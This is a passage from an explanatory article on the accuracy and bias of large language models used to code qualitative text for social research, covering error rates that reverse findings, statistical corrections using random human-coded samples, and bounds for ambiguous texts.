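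The softer wording seems right. An F1 of 0.54 still means many mistakes, and iQual needed hundreds of coded interviews, while a few hundred coded answers might be enough to check a language model. The bias test also favoured iQual somewhat, because GPT-3.5 made three times as many errors, and a pattern is easier to detect when there are more errors. The test counted errors against the sociologists' labels, which were treated as correct. If the sociologists had read refugees' answers differently from other people's, iQual would have learned to do the same and still passed.

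### Do later models make the same kind of error?

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the Rohingya interview coding with a current model. The 2025 version of the paper lists Llama 3 among its keywords, and the main conclusion in its abstract is unchanged.

The closest later test was more reassuring. Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, studied 8,479 chat messages from online teams planning a fundraiser, choosing an apartment or working out which numbers a set of letters stood for. Two trained people and ChatGPT coded each message for its function, such as asking for information or sharing it. ChatGPT agreed with the human coders as consistently across gender and racial groups as the two people agreed with each other.

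These codes require much simpler distinctions than the one between an ambition and an aspiration, and the Black, Hispanic and Asian groups had only 32 to 36 participants each. Equal agreement also doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Suppose a model wrongly adds a code to 5 of 100 messages by women and omits it from 5 of 100 messages by men that should have it. It agrees with the human on 95 percent of messages in both groups, yet its errors have created a 10-point difference between them. Comparing average scores, a usual check on automated scoring, would catch this, but Hao and colleagues left it out because their codes are categories and have no average. They could have compared how often each group received each code.

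*Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026) is closer in subject to the Rohingya interviews. An automated system created codes for interviews with survivors of firearm violence, and the codes left out up to 65 percent of what some survivors had been through. The paper attributes this to biases in the models and their safety guardrails, the training that makes them avoid certain content. If guardrails are the cause, the codes probably leave out the most from the most violent stories, and a comparison between those survivors and others would understate what they suffered.

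### Changing the model can change the finding

Because models make different errors, two teams that code the same texts with different models can reach different conclusions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes how overly lenient models make an online community look safer than it is, and how models that favor neutral labels make public opinion look less divided. A team that switches models halfway through a project could reverse its result without noticing.

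Yang and Wang tested whether coding errors distort findings by recoding the texts of two published studies with eight language models. In the first study, Kim and colleagues (2021) had measured how a reading programme affected young schoolchildren's essays. The effect was 0.44 with human scores and between 0.19 and 0.35 with the models' scores. All eight sets of model scores indicated that the programme worked, but the largest estimate was 84 percent higher than the smallest. A model's correlation with the human scores was a poor predictor of how close its estimate came to the human-scored effect. The model with the highest correlation (0.73) gave a modest effect, while the one with the largest effect, and so the closest, had a correlation of 0.65.

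The second study, by Rozenas and Stukal (2019), found that Russian state television was more likely to mention Russian officials in connection with good economic news than with bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed this finding. However, pairs of coders disagreed on 29 to 66 percent of the news items, a high rate for a yes-or-no question. Crowd workers supplied the original labels, so the original finding isn't necessarily right. The rule for what counts as attributing news to an official may have been too vague to determine which finding is right.

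### How often the conclusion is wrong

Two studies can't show how common such reversals are. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They ran 18 models on 37 coding tasks from 21 datasets, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from a model's labels with the one from human labels on the same texts.

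| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a difference when human labels show none | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Misses a difference that human labels show | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Finds the opposite difference | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 50% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three rows, so that hypotheses with and without a real difference count equally. GPT-4o had the lowest risk of the 18 models. It missed far fewer real differences than the small Llama model but produced false ones just as often. Random labels rarely produce a false difference because they are unrelated to the groups being compared. GPT-4o produced one 26 percent of the time, compared with about 5 percent for a valid test, which suggests that its errors were often related to the groups.

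Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. A difference with a p-value of 0.04 using human labels and 0.06 using a model's counts as a miss, although the two results are nearly the same. False findings were most common in such borderline cases, at close to 70 percent, but Baumann and colleagues also found many errors well away from the threshold. About half of the hypotheses compared texts that contained a certain keyword with texts that didn't. Because the keyword is in the text, it can affect the model's labels, so errors may be more closely tied to these groups than to something the text doesn't reveal, such as the author's age.

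The team also reports that tasks on which human coders agreed closely were no safer from distorted findings than others. This is weak evidence, because the team had removed texts on which the coders disagreed, which guaranteed perfect agreement on many tasks.

### What the prompt can and can't do

Baumann and colleagues looked for features that predicted a wrong conclusion. Whether the prompt included examples accounted for 0.1 percent of what their statistical model could explain, and the prompt's level of detail accounted for 0.01 percent. They conclude that careful prompting can't remove the risk of a wrong conclusion.

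That conclusion is reasonable, but the percentages make prompts look less important than they are. The statistical model explained only 15 percent of the variation. It also included label accuracy as a separate factor, so if a better prompt led to a correct conclusion by making the labels more accurate, that benefit was counted under accuracy instead of the prompt. The language models could also write at most 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, too few to reason before labeling, so the study did not test the kind of prompt that worked best for Dunivin.

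The same study also shows that wording can matter a great deal. By choosing among the models and prompts, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94 percent of the hypotheses where no real difference existed, and reversed 68 percent of the real differences. Many of the 18 models were small enough to make a reviewer suspicious, but even with only the seven best models, a researcher could have produced a false difference 70 percent of the time. A dishonest researcher could do this deliberately, and an honest one could do it by accident by trying several prompts and keeping the most "sensible" result.

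Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model and prompt before seeing any results, and reporting every combination tried. This makes it harder to pick a convenient answer, but it doesn't correct an error that all the combinations share.

### Correcting estimates with a random human-coded sample

*Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) presents design-based supervised learning, a method that uses human labels on some of the texts to correct estimates for all of them. In one simulation with labels that were 90 percent accurate, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. The correction raised this to about 95 percent.

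The model first labels every text. People then code a random sample, and the researcher replaces each label with a corrected value:

$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{Y}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi}\,(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

Here $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for text $i$, $Y_i$ is the human label, $R_i$ is 1 if a person coded the text and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the chance that a text was picked for human coding. The full method uses the same principle, but $\hat{Y}_i$ is the human label predicted from the model's label and other facts about the text.

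In the larger version of the opening example, each group has 1,000 interviews. In group B, 300 people express an aspiration and the model finds 150 of them. The team codes a random 200 interviews from each group, so $\pi$ is 0.2. Among the 200 from group B, it should find about 30 interviews with an aspiration that the model missed. Each has a model label of 0 and a human label of 1, so its corrected value is 0 + (1 / 0.2) × 1 = 5. It counts for itself and for four similar misses that nobody checked. With 30 such interviews, the corrected total is 150 + 30 × 5 = 300, which removes the false difference between the groups.

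The sample might contain 25 misses or 35, so the corrected difference would typically be off by about 2 points. If the team used only the 400 interviews it had coded itself, the difference would typically be off by about 4 points. The model's labels are therefore still useful in this example, even though they would have been badly misleading on their own.

The correction works however biased the model is, but every text must have a known, nonzero chance of being picked for hand-coding. A team may pick difficult texts more often if it records the probabilities. It can't hand-code only the texts on which several models disagree, because the others would then have no chance of being picked.

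The method also assumes that the human labels are right. If the coders miss aspirations in group B, the corrected estimate will repeat their error, and its confidence interval won't reflect it. The method corrects totals and comparisons, not individual labels, so a researcher who wants to quote a passage still has to read it. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* recommends free software for such corrections, including the dsl package for this method.

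### Is the correction worth using?

In tests by Baumann and colleagues, this method and a related one, which samples more of the texts a model is likely to get wrong, greatly reduced false findings. But they also missed many more real differences, up to 60 percentage points more than simply mixing human and model labels. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave the lowest overall risk, about 20 percent. With only 100 human labels, false differences appeared about 10 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent or more when researchers used model labels without correction.

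Models may still be useful for most projects. The comparison favored the human labels because they were also part of the full set that defined the right answer, and in the smallest datasets they could make up as much as 70 percent of it. A sample of 1,000 from a million posts would not have this advantage. When a team had very few human labels, adding a strong model's labels reduced the overall risk. A team should use the correction or the human labels alone if its main concern is reporting a false finding. If it is more worried about missing a real effect, it might accept more false positives and check them afterwards.

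### Reporting a range when texts are ambiguous

A label can be corrected only if there is a right answer. For texts that careful readers can reasonably code either way, Nakamura and colleagues propose ambiguity-aware bounds, which show how far a result could move depending on how those texts are coded.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 texts are ambiguous and that 240 of the other 800 have the code. Counting none of the ambiguous texts as having the code gives a share of 240 / 1,000 = 0.24, and counting all of them gives 440 / 1,000 = 0.44. The team would report that the share is between 0.24 and 0.44. Unlike a confidence interval, this range won't narrow as the sample grows, because about the same proportion of the new texts will be ambiguous.

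A team can use the same correction to estimate how many texts are ambiguous. It counts the texts on which several models disagree, then has people check a random sample of the whole set for ambiguous texts that the models agreed on. Suppose the models disagree on 150 of 1,000 texts, and people find 5 ambiguous texts that the models agreed on in a random sample of 100. Each of the 5 represents 10 texts in the whole set, so the estimate rises from 150 to 200.

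The bounds assume less about human labels than Egami's method does. They don't require a correct answer for the ambiguous texts, and a person or a model can label the clear ones. But in the basic version the labels for the clear texts must be correct, so a model that misses clear aspirations in one group would still distort the result. People also have to decide which texts are ambiguous. Nakamura and colleagues advise them to mark a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible reading, because the true value can fall outside the range if they mark too few, whereas extra marks only widen it.

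The range quickly becomes wide when a study compares groups. Suppose a second group of 1,000 texts also has 200 ambiguous ones, but only 100 of its clear texts have the code, so its share is between 0.10 and 0.30. The first group's share could then be anywhere from 34 points above the second's to 6 points below it. When both groups have the same proportion of ambiguous texts, the bounds show which group has the higher share only if the gap among the clear texts, measured as a share of all texts, is larger than that proportion. Here the gap is 14 points and the proportion is 20 percent, so the team would have to make its coding rules more precise before it could say that the groups differ.
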